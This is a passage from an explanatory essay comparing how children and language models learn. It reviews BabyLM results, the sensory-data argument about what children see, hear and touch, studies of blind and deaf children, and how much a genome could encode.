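The lower scores in 2025 suggest that some of the earlier success came from repetition, although the models also differ in other ways. Hu and colleagues found that entries that used more training computation tended to score higher. With the limit in place, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and score in either text track.

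The human-likeness prizes went to different models. The human-likeness score measures, among other things, whether a model has difficulty with the same words that slow human readers down, and whether it learns words in roughly the order children do. The Strict-Small winner, MoEP, changed the architecture by sending each word through only some of the network's modules. It scored 31.5 for human-likeness, against 19.8 for the best baseline, but did worse than GPT-BERT on the language tasks. So a model can behave more like people without learning more from the same text.

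*BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth edition of the BabyLM challenge, which adds a multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese. Its workshop is planned for late October 2026.

### Beating a model trained on trillions of words

According to the summary of the 2023 findings, the winning entries "outperformed models trained on trillions of words". This is true of the overall score, but it falls far short of showing that a better transformer can learn as much from 100 million words as other models learn from trillions. Such a result would have nearly closed the gap between people and machines in the competition's first year.

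Only one model in the comparison, Meta's Llama 2, was trained on trillions of words (2 trillion tokens). The other large model, RoBERTa, was trained on about 30 billion words and scored 87 on BLiMP, compared with 85 for ELC-BERT.

| Test | Share of overall score | ELC-BERT, 100 million words | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 50% (with the supplement) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Extra pairs on dialogue and questions | (the supplement) | 0.77 | 0.75 |
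| Comprehension tasks (GLUE) | 30% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Preference for grammatical rules (MSGS) | 20% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Overall | | 0.74 | 0.71 |

ELC-BERT's lead comes from the last test, MSGS. In this test, researchers train the model further on labelled sentences that fit two rules equally well, a grammatical one, such as whether the sentence contains an adjective, and a superficial one, such as whether it contains the word "the". They then test the model on sentences where the two rules disagree. A score of 1 means that the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always follows the superficial one. If we leave out MSGS and keep the other tests' weights, Llama 2 leads by about 0.01. The MSGS score is also uncertain, because Bazin and colleagues quote 0.10 for what seems to be the same model. With that figure, Llama 2 would lead even with MSGS included.

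The comprehension tasks also did not compare the models on quite equal terms. The small models were trained further on labelled examples of each task, while Llama 2 was given examples only in its prompt. When the organisers tested small baseline models without that further training, they did no better than chance. Llama 2 could also do many things that the comparison did not cover, such as answering questions about history or writing computer code.

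The result shows that a modest network can learn to recognise most of the grammar in BLiMP from as many words as a child hears, rather than trillions, provided it is trained on the same words hundreds of times.

### Easy sentences first

Curriculum learning, which orders a model's training text from simple to complex, produced no consistent gain in most of the forms tried in 2023. It imitates the way children hear short, simple sentences before long ones. It was the most popular approach that year, and 13 of the 31 teams tried it. They sorted text by sentence length, word rarity or grammatical complexity, or let the vocabulary grow during training. One team systematically tested the common types of curriculum and found no widespread improvement from any of them.

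Curricula were popular again in 2025, and this time some of them worked. The successful ones selected text based on the model's progress, for instance by picking the sentences it predicted least well or those with the largest effect on its predictions. Few parents could select what a child hears this way. According to Charpentier and colleagues, the gain came from grouping sentences with similar effects, which made training steadier, and not from moving from easy to hard.

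The failures show that training today's networks on sentences in the order children hear them isn't enough by itself to make the networks learn like children. Simple speech may still help children, since a brain might exploit it in a way that a transformer can't.

Changing the text in other ways has worked better. The winner of the 2023 Loose track, which allowed the same 100 million words plus other kinds of data, combined passages from different sources to make new training examples. It did this 40 times for each passage, which worked better than training on the original text 40 times. A participant in the 2024 competition also reports, in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), that recombining data can help make up for having less of it.

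### Pictures and teachers

Entries that learn from more than text have done badly. In 2023 a few teams added images, speech recordings or music, and saw small gains at best. The organisers added a dedicated image-and-text track in 2024, and none of the entries beat the baselines. The track's only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on the visual tests, compared with 49.7 for the best baseline.

The set-up may partly explain the poor results. Half of the 100 million words in this track's corpus are captions, which leaves only 50 million words of ordinary text. The organisers also supplied the images as summaries produced by another network, and Ganescu and colleagues argue in a workshop paper that this held the models back. They also describe a model that did beat the baselines by controlling, word by word, how much the image affected its prediction. So the poor results mostly show that few people have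 found a good way to train small models on pictures and text together.

Another track tested conversation, letting the small model write its own text and get feedback from a larger one, usually a version of Meta's Llama. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories and Llama scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, barely above the 54.1 of the organisers' teacher-and-student baseline and well below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT reached through pretraining on text. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that this kind of teaching is not yet as effective as plain pretraining. Llama's scores are a poor substitute for feedback from a parent, who can see what the child is trying to do.

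### Speech to children

Bazin and colleagues used a set of representative experiments to test whether models do better when their training text is more like what children hear. The results were mixed. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of transcribed conversation with children scored 61 per cent on BLiMP, and so did GPT-2 models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. The two groups also tied on a similar test that uses only words common in speech to children.

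Results were different on PoSH-Bench, a test that concentrates on harder constructions, which children master early even though they seldom hear clear examples. One example is the rule that lets English speakers shorten "want to" to "wanna" in some questions but not in others. Trained on 10 million words, mostly speech, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent, compared with 49 per cent when trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. With 50 million words, the scores were 69 and 57 per cent. But on forming questions, the models stayed close to chance with either kind of text.

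Bazin and colleagues infer from these mixed results that language models and children learn by different computational principles. They reason that if a model learned as a child does, making its input more childlike should make a clear difference. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Agreement like that between "Mary" and "likes" occurs in any English text, so a tie on BLiMP is unsurprising, and the realistic text did help on the harder test. Transcripts also leave out who is talking and what they are pointing at.

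Bazin and colleagues' objection to repetition is stronger. A model that reads 100 million words ten times gets much more training input than a child who hears them once. People may replay some memories, but they don't replay everything they hear word for word ten times, and Bazin and colleagues rightly complain that the organisers gave little justification for such a large assumption. Researchers also don't agree on what a realistic corpus is. By Bazin and colleagues' estimate, only about 19 per cent of the 2024 winner's training text was transcribed speech, and the 2025 Strict-Small winner's included no speech to children.

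Does the architecture matter when the text really is speech to children? Yedetore and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a transformer and an LSTM, both trained on 9.6 million words of transcripts. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, instead of looking back at the earlier words themselves as a transformer does. The researchers tested whether the networks could turn statements into questions. Bazin and colleagues illustrate the problem with this statement:

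- Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike.

The correct rule uses the sentence's structure to find the main verb's "does" and moves it to the front: "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" A rule based only on word order, which moves the first "does" or "doesn't", would produce "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" The two rules give the same result for simple sentences, which are most of what children hear.

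The transformer followed the correct rule in 26 per cent of cases and the LSTM in 15 per cent. Choosing between the rules at random would give 50 per cent, so both networks had mostly learned the wrong one. Lan and colleagues then tested the same networks on two rarer kinds of question. On questions that leave two gaps in the sentence, such as "Which article did you file without reading?", the LSTM scored 49 per cent and the transformer 31. On questions that join two verbs, such as "Which article did you file and read?", the transformer scored 69 per cent and the LSTM 21. Neither architecture was reliably better, though they differ more from each other than any two BabyLM winners do.

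In 2024, Hu and colleagues likewise found that recurrent networks performed about as well as transformers. A 2025 workshop entry replaced attention, the transformer's usual way of using earlier words, with a newer relative of the LSTM. The resulting model scored better on some tests, especially when trained with a different optimiser, the part of the training program that sets how far to move each parameter.

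These failures matter for an old argument in linguistics. Noam Chomsky held that children hear too little to work out the rules of grammar from examples alone, and so must be born with some of them. Some researchers have claimed that language models refute him, since they learn grammar without built-in rules. Bazin and colleagues reply that models trained on a child's number of words haven't learned enough grammar to refute him. They add that these results don't prove Chomsky right either, since a network that nobody has built yet might succeed.

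### How much of the gap has closed

We can estimate how much the known improvements reduce the text needed to learn common grammar. Several small models with RoBERTa's architecture, trained on Wikipedia and similar text, scored 59 per cent on BLiMP after 1 million words, 73 per cent after 10 million and 80 per cent after 100 million. ELC-BERT reached 80 per cent with 10 million words, a tenth as many, but made 2,000 passes over them.

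The 2025 baselines allow a cleaner comparison, because all of them made ten passes over the same corpus. On the average of the language tasks, GPT-2 scored 55.4 with 100 million words, while the version of GPT-BERT trained almost entirely to predict the next word scored 56.1 with 10 million. This is again at least a tenfold reduction in data. The objective was nearly the same, so most of the improvement must come from the architecture or the training settings. The settings could account for a good part of it. GPT-BERT's training steps were up to 140 times as large as GPT-2's, and Charpentier and colleagues call their GPT-2 baseline "naive". They also report that at this scale, small choices about how to split text into tokens or how long each passage should be often help as much as a new architecture.

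So architecture accounts for at most about a factor of ten here, and probably less. That is small next to a gap of 10,000 or more, but the gap is not that large for common grammar. Much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words. Training RoBERTa's architecture on 30 billion words instead of 100 million raised its score by only seven points, and ELC-BERT gained five of those points without the extra text. A single human judge scores about three points above the best BabyLM model, and the pooled human judgement scores ten points above it. A real difference remains on rarer constructions, where no known architecture has made much progress with a child's number of words.

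The models are much further behind in knowledge and reasoning than in grammar. EWoK tests everyday knowledge the way BLiMP tests grammar, with pairs in which one version makes sense and the other doesn't. In 2024 the models scored close to chance, which is 50 per cent, and in 2025 most were still within a few points of it. Scores on another test, which involves tracking objects as someone moves them between boxes, didn't rise steadily as models trained on more text. Some models started well, got worse and then recovered. Askari and colleagues tested whether models detect when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

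Better architecture has therefore closed almost none of this part of the gap, and a different architecture might not close it either. A five-year-old has learned from dropping cups that they fall, but film subtitles rarely mention this. A model with a perfect architecture might still do badly on EWoK if its training text didn't contain the facts.

That excuse is less convincing for in-context learning. In 2025 the organisers hoped to test comprehension through prompts alone, without extra training, but their models couldn't reliably do the tasks that way. They cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that the circuits needed for this ability form only after a model has read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times the words in the Strict track. So the best current models matched college students at unfamiliar text games using an ability that no BabyLM design has reliably acquired from as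 many words as a child hears.

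## Do sight, touch and movement give children the missing data?

A two-year-old who hears the word "cup" has usually seen, gripped and dropped one. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that children have more data than language models once this experience is counted.

### Counting bytes

LeCun worked through the figures in a 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He assumed that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, and that a language model trains on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each. The ratio of the child's visual data to the model's text is then:

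$$\frac{16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 20{,}000{,}000}{10^{13} \times 2} \approx 58$$

*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) calculates the 20 megabytes per second by assuming two eyes, a million nerve fibres per eye and ten bytes per fibre per second. Its summary rounds the result to 50 times more data.

LeCun's rate of ten bytes, or 80 bits, a second per fibre is the weakest of these numbers, because measured rates are much lower. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed short films of natural scenes to isolated guinea-pig retinas, 60 to 100 times each, and recorded the cells whose fibres make up the optic nerve. The parts of a cell's response that repeat from one showing to the next carry information about the film, and the rest is noise. Depending on their type, the cells carried 6 to 13 bits a second on average. That adds up to about 875,000 bits a second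 for the guinea pig's 100,000 fibres, and roughly 10 million for a human eye. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports other measurements ranging from about 2 bits a second in rabbit cells to 21 in guinea-pig cells.

The LessWrong essay makes two more corrections. A person's eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps 20 per cent to the information from the first, and the largest open training corpus has grown to 40 trillion tokens. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it, and the last column uses the essay's estimate of 200 million waking seconds by age 12.

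| Change to the calculation | Visual data ÷ text, age 4 | Visual data ÷ text, age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2024 figures | 58 | 200 |
| 10 bits per fibre per second, not 80 | 7 | 25 |
| Second eye adds 20%, not 100% | 4 | 15 |
| 40 trillion tokens, not 10 trillion | 1 | 4 |
| 4 bits of information per token, not 16 | 4 | 15 |

A computer stores a token in two bytes, but English is so predictable that a four-character token carries only about four bits of information. The essayist therefore prefers the ratio of 15 in the last row. But this calculation removes the redundancy from the text while leaving most of it in the visual data. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, although neighbouring cells often respond to the same edge, and they warned that a proper total would have to allow for this. The calculation also ignores repetition over time, such as a kitchen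 looking much the same at noon as it did at breakfast. A fair ratio must be lower than 15, but nobody has measured how much lower.

LeCun now makes a smaller claim. In a 2026 talk in Paris, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimated that all the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual data each come to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes.

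### How much of it is worth learning from?

Even that tie depends on where between the eye and the brain we count the data. According to *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, about 10 billion bits a second reach the retina, a million leave it, and 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. A four-year-old has taken in about 900 times as many bytes as a 40-trillion-token corpus occupies if we use the first rate, but less than a thousandth as many if we use the last. Information that affects the outcome of a task flows even more slowly, at only about 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing and memorising, according to a survey by Zheng and Meister cited in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026).

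In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen therefore calls the raw bitrate meaningless. He adds that attempts to measure a picture's content usually put it at the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. A person who saw a completely new picture worth 300 tokens every waking second until the age of 18 would take in about 110 billion tokens, which agrees with Patel's estimate that the senses supply tens to hundreds of billions. This total is about 400 times what the person hears and reads, but only about 1/350 of the largest open text corpus.

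LeCun has replied that self-supervised learning, which means learning to predict parts of the data from other parts without labels, needs redundancy. He is right that a stream with no redundancy would be pure noise, with nothing to learn. A network can discover that objects persist only because one frame resembles the next. But a child surely learns less from the thousandth hour in the same kitchen than from the first, even though both hours add equally to a byte count.

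The learner also has to be able to use the video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that self-supervised learning has turned out to be much harder from video than from text. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no model can usefully do this for every possible next frame. When a camera pans across a room, for example, the earlier frames don't determine the pattern on the carpet. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains one network to summarise a scene and another to predict the summary of a missing part. The summary can leave out details such as the carpet's pattern. LeCun doesn't think missing data explains the whole gap, because he thinks today's language models couldn't learn what a child learns even if they had the child's video. This makes him a defender of the argument from the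 brain.

### People without sight or hearing

Patel and Byrnes cite no studies for their point that blind people are as intelligent as everyone else, but research on blind people's language largely supports it. In 2024 Erin Campbell and colleagues compared the vocabularies of 40 blind toddlers with those of more than 6,000 sighted children. The blind toddlers knew the same kinds of words but were about half a year behind on average, with a lot of variation. Their average age was two, so very roughly, they had needed 24 months to learn what sighted children learn in 18, or a third more experience.

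Blind people even learn much of the vocabulary of sight. Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2019 that blind adults judge the meanings of verbs such as "peek", "stare" and "sparkle" much as sighted adults do, though the two groups disagree more about the colours of animals. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind three-year-old who raised her hands when told to "look up", while sighted children wearing blindfolds raised their faces. She had worked out a meaning for "look" that suited the way she explored, with her hands. Abstract reasoning doesn't seem to require sight either. In 2018 Marie Amalric and colleagues scanned three blind mathematicians, one of them blind from birth, and found that mathematical statements activated the same network of brain regions as in sighted mathematicians.

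LeCun answers that blind children get their data through touch, as IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports. He told Fridman that touch has a bandwidth similar to that of sight (also quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*). This looks too high. Anatomists estimate that about 230,000 nerve fibres serve touch across the whole body, roughly a ninth of the number in the two optic nerves, and most of them fire little unless something moves against the skin. The LessWrong essay suggests that all the other senses together might double the visual total, so a blind child would still receive half as much data as a sighted child. Byrnes guesses, without having checked, that more than 99 per cent of sensory data is visual. If he is right, a blind 12-year-old would have received less information than a large text corpus contains, even by the essay's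 generous way of counting.

Studies of deaf people show how much language learning depends on exposure to language itself. Deaf children whose parents sign to them learn sign language on much the same schedule as hearing children learn speech. But most deaf children have hearing parents, and some encounter little language they can use until they start school. In 2002 Rachel Mayberry and colleagues tested deaf adults who had all started to learn American Sign Language late. Those who had heard and spoken English before losing their hearing understood sign language well, while those born deaf, who had had little early language, did much worse.

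The harm extends to reasoning about other people's beliefs. Brenda Schick and colleagues reported in 2007 that deaf children with signing deaf parents did as well as hearing children on false-belief tests, in which a child predicts what someone will do when that person is wrong about where an object is. Deaf children of hearing parents did worse, even when the test required very little language. All these children could see, so they had as much visual data as LeCun's four-year-old, but some of them had missed a few million words or signs a year. For learning language and reasoning about other minds, those words and signs seem to be far more useful per byte than visual data.

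Evidence from people who are both deaf and blind is less decisive than often claimed. Helen Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old. In the 1980s, Carol Chomsky studied three deafblind adults who followed speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and throat. Their English was close to normal, but they too had lost their sight and hearing during childhood. People born without either sense are rare, many have other disabilities, and few become fluent in a language. Byrnes's claim that deafblind people are basically as competent as anyone else holds for some remarkable individuals, but nobody has shown it for people who never saw or heard anything. The successful cases do show that people can take in enough language by touch to become educated.

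Moving about teaches an animal to steer by sight, but general reasoning can evidently develop with very little movement. In a classic 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens so that one walked around a drum while the other rode in a basket that copied its movements. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to place its paws properly and avoid a drop. The kittens that rode recovered after a couple of days of moving freely. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, may never crawl or walk, yet when Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested such children in 2002, their average intelligence was normal.

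Unlike a text-only model, all of these people have bodies and at least some working senses. They might learn most of what can be learned from a sensory stream from its first small part, including that objects are solid, that effects follow causes, and that other people want things. Blind people's intelligence refutes the claim that intelligence requires 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of video, but it doesn't show how a mind would develop without any sensory experience.

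### Networks that watch a child's video

Researchers can also approach the question by training a network on what a child sees. The SAYCam recordings come from three children who wore head cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In 2024 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on 200 hours of recordings from one child, little more than 1 per cent of the time a four-year-old has spent awake. The networks started from random parameters and received no labels. Orhan and Lake then tested whether a simple classifier could use the networks' internal signals to identify objects and scenes. On average, the best networks performed about 70 per cent as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. When the researchers hid part of an object, networks trained to fill in the gap could restore its rough outline and colour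 but not its finer details.

Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues added words in the same year. They paired frames from 61 hours of one child's video with 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to give a frame and an utterance similar internal codes if they occurred together, and different codes otherwise. It was then shown four frames from the child's own video and picked the one that matched a given word 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 25 per cent. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 67 per cent on the same test.

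The 10,000-fold difference in data overstates the smaller network's efficiency, because that network had seen this child's home and CLIP had not. On clean photographs of unfamiliar objects, its score fell to 35 per cent. It also learned mostly nouns for visible things, from transcripts in which people had already divided the speech into words. Still, the result shows that a generic network can connect several dozen words with objects using a small sample of one child's experience, without innate knowledge of what words refer to. The test, though, was to pick the right picture out of four, and a two-year-old can do much more than that with a word like "ball".

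Orhan has twice estimated how much natural visual experience networks would need to recognise objects in ImageNet as well as people do. In 2021 he extrapolated from the learning curves of several methods and concluded that they would need at least a million years. In 2023 he scaled up the network and the image resolution along with the amount of video, and estimated that 20,000 hours, about as long as a five-year-old has been awake, would be enough for a network with 2.5 billion parameters. This was also an extrapolation, because his largest run at that point used 5,000 hours and a network a quarter of that size. Still, changing the assumptions about size and resolution lowered the estimate by at least five orders of magnitude, with no new architecture.

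Better recordings haven't yet confirmed the optimistic forecast. In 2024, Bria Long, Michael Frank and colleagues released BabyView, a collection of 493 hours of sharper video from children aged six months to five years, recorded with a wider vertical view and motion sensors on the camera. Networks improved as they trained on more of it, but did worse than networks trained on curated collections, particularly at vision. This may be because babies spend a lot of time looking at the same few rooms, while photographs people choose to put on the web usually show something clearly.

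A network may need relatively little video to learn basic physics. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a network of the type LeCun advocates, with a method from infant psychology. They showed it pairs of films, one of which was physically impossible (for example, an object vanished while behind a screen), and measured which film produced the larger prediction error. V-JEPA told the films apart reliably, while networks that predicted pixels and language models that accept video stayed closer to chance. Even a version trained on one week of unique video, an amount a child has seen within a couple of weeks of birth, did better than chance. The poor results of pixel prediction suggest that most networks lacked a suitable training objective rather than enough video.

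### Chicks and transformers in the same room

A camera on a child's head records only a fraction of what the child sees, and researchers can't control the rest. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University avoids both problems by raising newborn chicks in chambers whose walls are screens. The chicks hatch in darkness, so they first see anything in the chamber. For the first week they see a single virtual object, which rocks back and forth through 60 degrees, and they imprint on it as if it were their mother. In the second week one screen shows this object from new angles and another shows a different object, while cameras record where the chick spends its time. In Wood's original 2013 experiment, chicks recognised their object across 11 new ranges of viewpoint.

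In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a simulated chick around it, and used what it saw to train vision transformers from random parameters. The training objective was to give similar internal codes to images seen close together in time, which favours whatever stays constant as the object turns, such as its identity. The transformers then solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks, and the researchers concluded that transformers need no more data than newborn visual systems. Donsuk Lee and colleagues had found the same in 2021 with convolutional networks, an older architecture that applies the same small filters across the whole image.

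The transformer did as well as the chick without the chick's innate advantages. A chick's visual system has evolved over hundreds of millions of years, spontaneous activity has helped to wire it inside the egg, and the chick hatches with a preference for hen-like shapes. If evolution had given the chick a big advantage on this particular task, a randomly initialized network with the same experience should have done worse.

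The test is a more serious weakness. To find out what a transformer had learned, the researchers trained a classifier on its internal codes using labelled images of the objects, whereas a chick walks towards its "mother" without any labelled examples. The chick also has to pick out the object from its surroundings and steer itself there, and the transformer did neither. The experiment shows that one component of fast animal learning, recognising a thing from new angles, needs no special architecture.

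The order of the images also matters. In other experiments by the Woods, chicks that saw an object's views in scrambled order were much worse at recognising it from new angles than chicks that saw it move smoothly, although the individual views were the same. Everyday experience supplies data in a helpful order that a shuffled set of photographs lacks, however large the set is.

### Do images and robots improve language models?

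If missing senses explained most of the gap, language models should need far less text once they are also trained on images. Developers have had plenty of opportunity to notice such an effect. Google, for example, has trained its Gemini models on images, audio and video as well as text since the first version in 2023. Byrnes also points out that anyone who counts a child's visual data should count the pictures in frontier models' training data.

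So far the gains for language have been small. Branwen observes that training on several kinds of data hasn't greatly changed the exponents of scaling laws, which determine how quickly error falls as data grows. The most favourable result comes from Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta, who trained over 250 models on mixtures of text, images, speech and other data in 2023. Mixing kinds of data hurt small models, which had too little capacity for all of them, but began to help larger ones. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text did better than separate models trained on each. This benefit is still far smaller than a thousandfold reduction in the text required.

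Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas tested whether vision helps more when a model has only a child-sized amount of text. They trained small models on captions with and without the pictures. The pictures helped the models learn word meanings, but almost only when there was very little text, and the benefit sometimes disappeared once the models could also learn from the surrounding words. The researchers concluded that current methods fail to use visual information well, and the image-and-text entries in BabyLM support that conclusion.

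Robot data has done even less for language. Branwen says that training on it has shown no transfer to other tasks, and gives the example of Gato, a DeepMind network that learned to play games, caption images and control a robot arm. Transfer in the opposite direction is common. Google's PaLM-E, a 2023 language model trained further on images and robot tasks, learned robot tasks better because of its training on web text and images. The smallest version lost 87 per cent of its performance on language-generation tests, while the largest, with 562 billion parameters, lost about 4 per cent. A large enough model could therefore learn to control a robot with little loss of language ability, but the robot training didn't improve its language.

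These failures aren't conclusive. Robot datasets are tiny beside web text and cover a narrow range of tasks, and a model that has already read about falling cups many times may learn little more from seeing one fall. LeCun dismissed the language models of 2024 that could take in images as "basically hacks", because their developers attached a vision system to a language model instead of training a model to understand the world from video. If he is right, sensory data will help only when someone finds the right way to learn from it. The improvement would then come from both the data and a better training objective or architecture.

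### What the senses can account for

If each of the 110 billion sensory tokens were as useful for learning as a token of text, they would account for a factor of about 400 in the gap. Evidence from blind children suggests a far smaller factor for language. Sight seems to reduce the experience a toddler needs to learn a given vocabulary by about a quarter, a factor of 1.3. The other senses must add something, since no child learns words without any of them, but no experiment has measured how much. A factor of ten for all the senses together seems generous for language and abstract reasoning. Applied to an adult's 200 million words, it would reduce the ratio for a 40-trillion-token corpus from 150,000 to 15,000.

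The senses could account for nearly all of the gap in everyday physical knowledge, which V-JEPA began to learn from a week of video. But missing senses explain almost none of the gap in driving, because a Waymo car has cameras, radar and laser scanners pointing in every direction and takes in more data about the road in an hour than a teenage driver does.

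## How much of the head start comes from evolution?

A teenager learning to drive already has years of experience with seeing and moving, and a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. A common reply to the argument from the brain is that evolution served as pretraining. On this view, the few million words a child hears each year are like the small dataset a developer uses to fine-tune a pretrained model. A model's trillions of training tokens should instead be compared with the experience of all the child's ancestors, back to the first animals with nerves.

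Animals inherit some abilities. *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions newly hatched turtles that head for the sea and mice that react to a looming shape. People disagree about how much know-how animals can inherit and whether it makes later learning fast.

### What fits in a genome

Patel's objection was that a trained network wouldn't fit. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* he gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which is what it would take up in a text file that spends a whole byte on each letter of DNA. But DNA has only four letters, so each one carries at most two bits:

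$$3 \times 10^9 \text{ letters} \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 750 \text{ megabytes}$$

As *Lost in translation* points out, 750 megabytes is roughly what an old compact disc holds, and this figure makes Patel's objection four times stronger. Even 750 megabytes is generous, because Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection maintains only about 8 per cent of human DNA, or about 60 megabytes. Those have to specify the liver and the immune system as well as the brain.

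The table compares the genome with the things it would have to store. The model in the second row has 5 trillion parameters, which Patel takes as typical of the largest current models. The last row shows how much space it would take to list which neurons in the cortex connect to which, as calculated in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024).

| What has to be stored | Size | Multiple of the genome |
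|---|---|---|
| The whole human genome | 750 megabytes | 1 |
| 5 trillion parameters, one byte each | 5 terabytes | 6,700 |
| 100 trillion synapses, one bit each | 12.5 terabytes | 17,000 |
| A list of the cortex's connections | 260 terabytes | 350,000 |

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which ones connect takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome could hold that table 2,000 times over. A human genome is too small to hold such a table for a human brain, and Patel is right that babies don't inherit anything like a trained model.

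But a prior can save far more data than it takes to store. Suppose a learner has to predict how a machine will respond to each of a million settings. With no assumptions, it needs a million examples. If it assumes the response rises in a straight line, it needs only two, and the assumption takes up a few bytes. So the size of the genome limits how much knowledge people can inherit, but not how much faster their inheritance lets them learn.

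It matters whether the prior that evolution supplies is content or structure. Content means particular facts and skills, such as knowing that ladders are for climbing, while structure means general constraints on how a learner is wired, what it can represent and what it looks for. A genome can hold plenty of structure but rather little content.

### Building a brain from rules

Shuvaev and colleagues give a simple example of how a short rule can specify a large network. The instruction "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid, and it is just as short for a billion neurons as for a hundred. Real neurons follow subtler rules. Growing nerve fibres find the right partners using marker molecules on the neurons' surfaces. Many brain regions also repeat the same small circuit, so the genome needs to describe it only once.

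People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). With these and the DNA that switches them on and off, a genome can define types of neuron, specify which types connect, and set a growth schedule that keeps some regions adaptable for years after others have settled. It can also set up reward signals such as hunger and pain. What the animal then learns can depend entirely on where it lives. For example, a rat pup is born with the tendency to map its surroundings, but it has to learn the map itself. When it first explores outside the nest, cells in its hippocampus begin to fire at particular places.

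Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain the "genomic bottleneck". He suspects that it is useful as well as unavoidable. If evolution can pass on only a summary of a good brain, the summary has to keep what matters most and leave out accidental details.

Zador, Shuvaev and colleagues tested this idea with two artificial networks. The larger one performs a task, and the smaller one represents the genome. Every neuron in the larger network has a label made of ones and zeros. The smaller network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair builds the larger network.

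To find a good "genome", the researchers first trained the larger network briefly on its task. They then adjusted the smaller network to reproduce the resulting connections as closely as it could, rebuilt the larger network from the smaller one, and started again. They ran this loop 500 times for recognising handwritten digits. The table shows how well the rebuilt networks did before any further training.

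| Task | Parameters in the larger network | Compression | Score when rebuilt | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a shooting game | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | close to fully trained | – |
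| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | – | 4.9-fold | close to fully trained | – |

Part of the compression in these ratios comes from starting with networks that were much too large. A single layer of 7,850 parameters can recognise about 92 per cent of handwritten digits, so most of the original 636,010 were never needed. Nobody has compressed a large language model through such a bottleneck. Compressibility also varies with the task. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that connections for a memory task stayed more complex, and so harder to compress, than those for working out whether a count is odd or even.

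To the researchers' surprise, the rebuilt networks didn't learn any faster. On the photographs they started at a higher score and then improved along the same curve as a network with random connections. The bottleneck had passed on mostly content, a compressed skill at one task. When the researchers retrained the digit network on a different task, recognising clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from scratch.

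Compression did preserve something more general in the early layers of the photograph network. The researchers moved only the first layer to a new task, reading house numbers, and left the other layers random. The network reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the training data with the compressed version of that layer, and after 4.8 passes with an exact copy. So compression had removed some detail that hindered learning the new task. Moving the last two layers instead of the first slowed learning.

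The simulated runner is another hint that compression can help. Without the bottleneck, it often learned to move by tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. After compression it ran normally, and it adapted much faster than the uncompressed version when the researchers increased gravity by 50%.

Evolution may also pass on ways of learning instead of finished connections. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies the bottleneck to plasticity rules, the formulas by which connections change with experience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome specifies only a range of likely strengths for each connection. Either kind of inheritance would be closer to structure than the skills Shuvaev and colleagues compressed, and a more plausible source of fast learning.

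### Taking priors away from people

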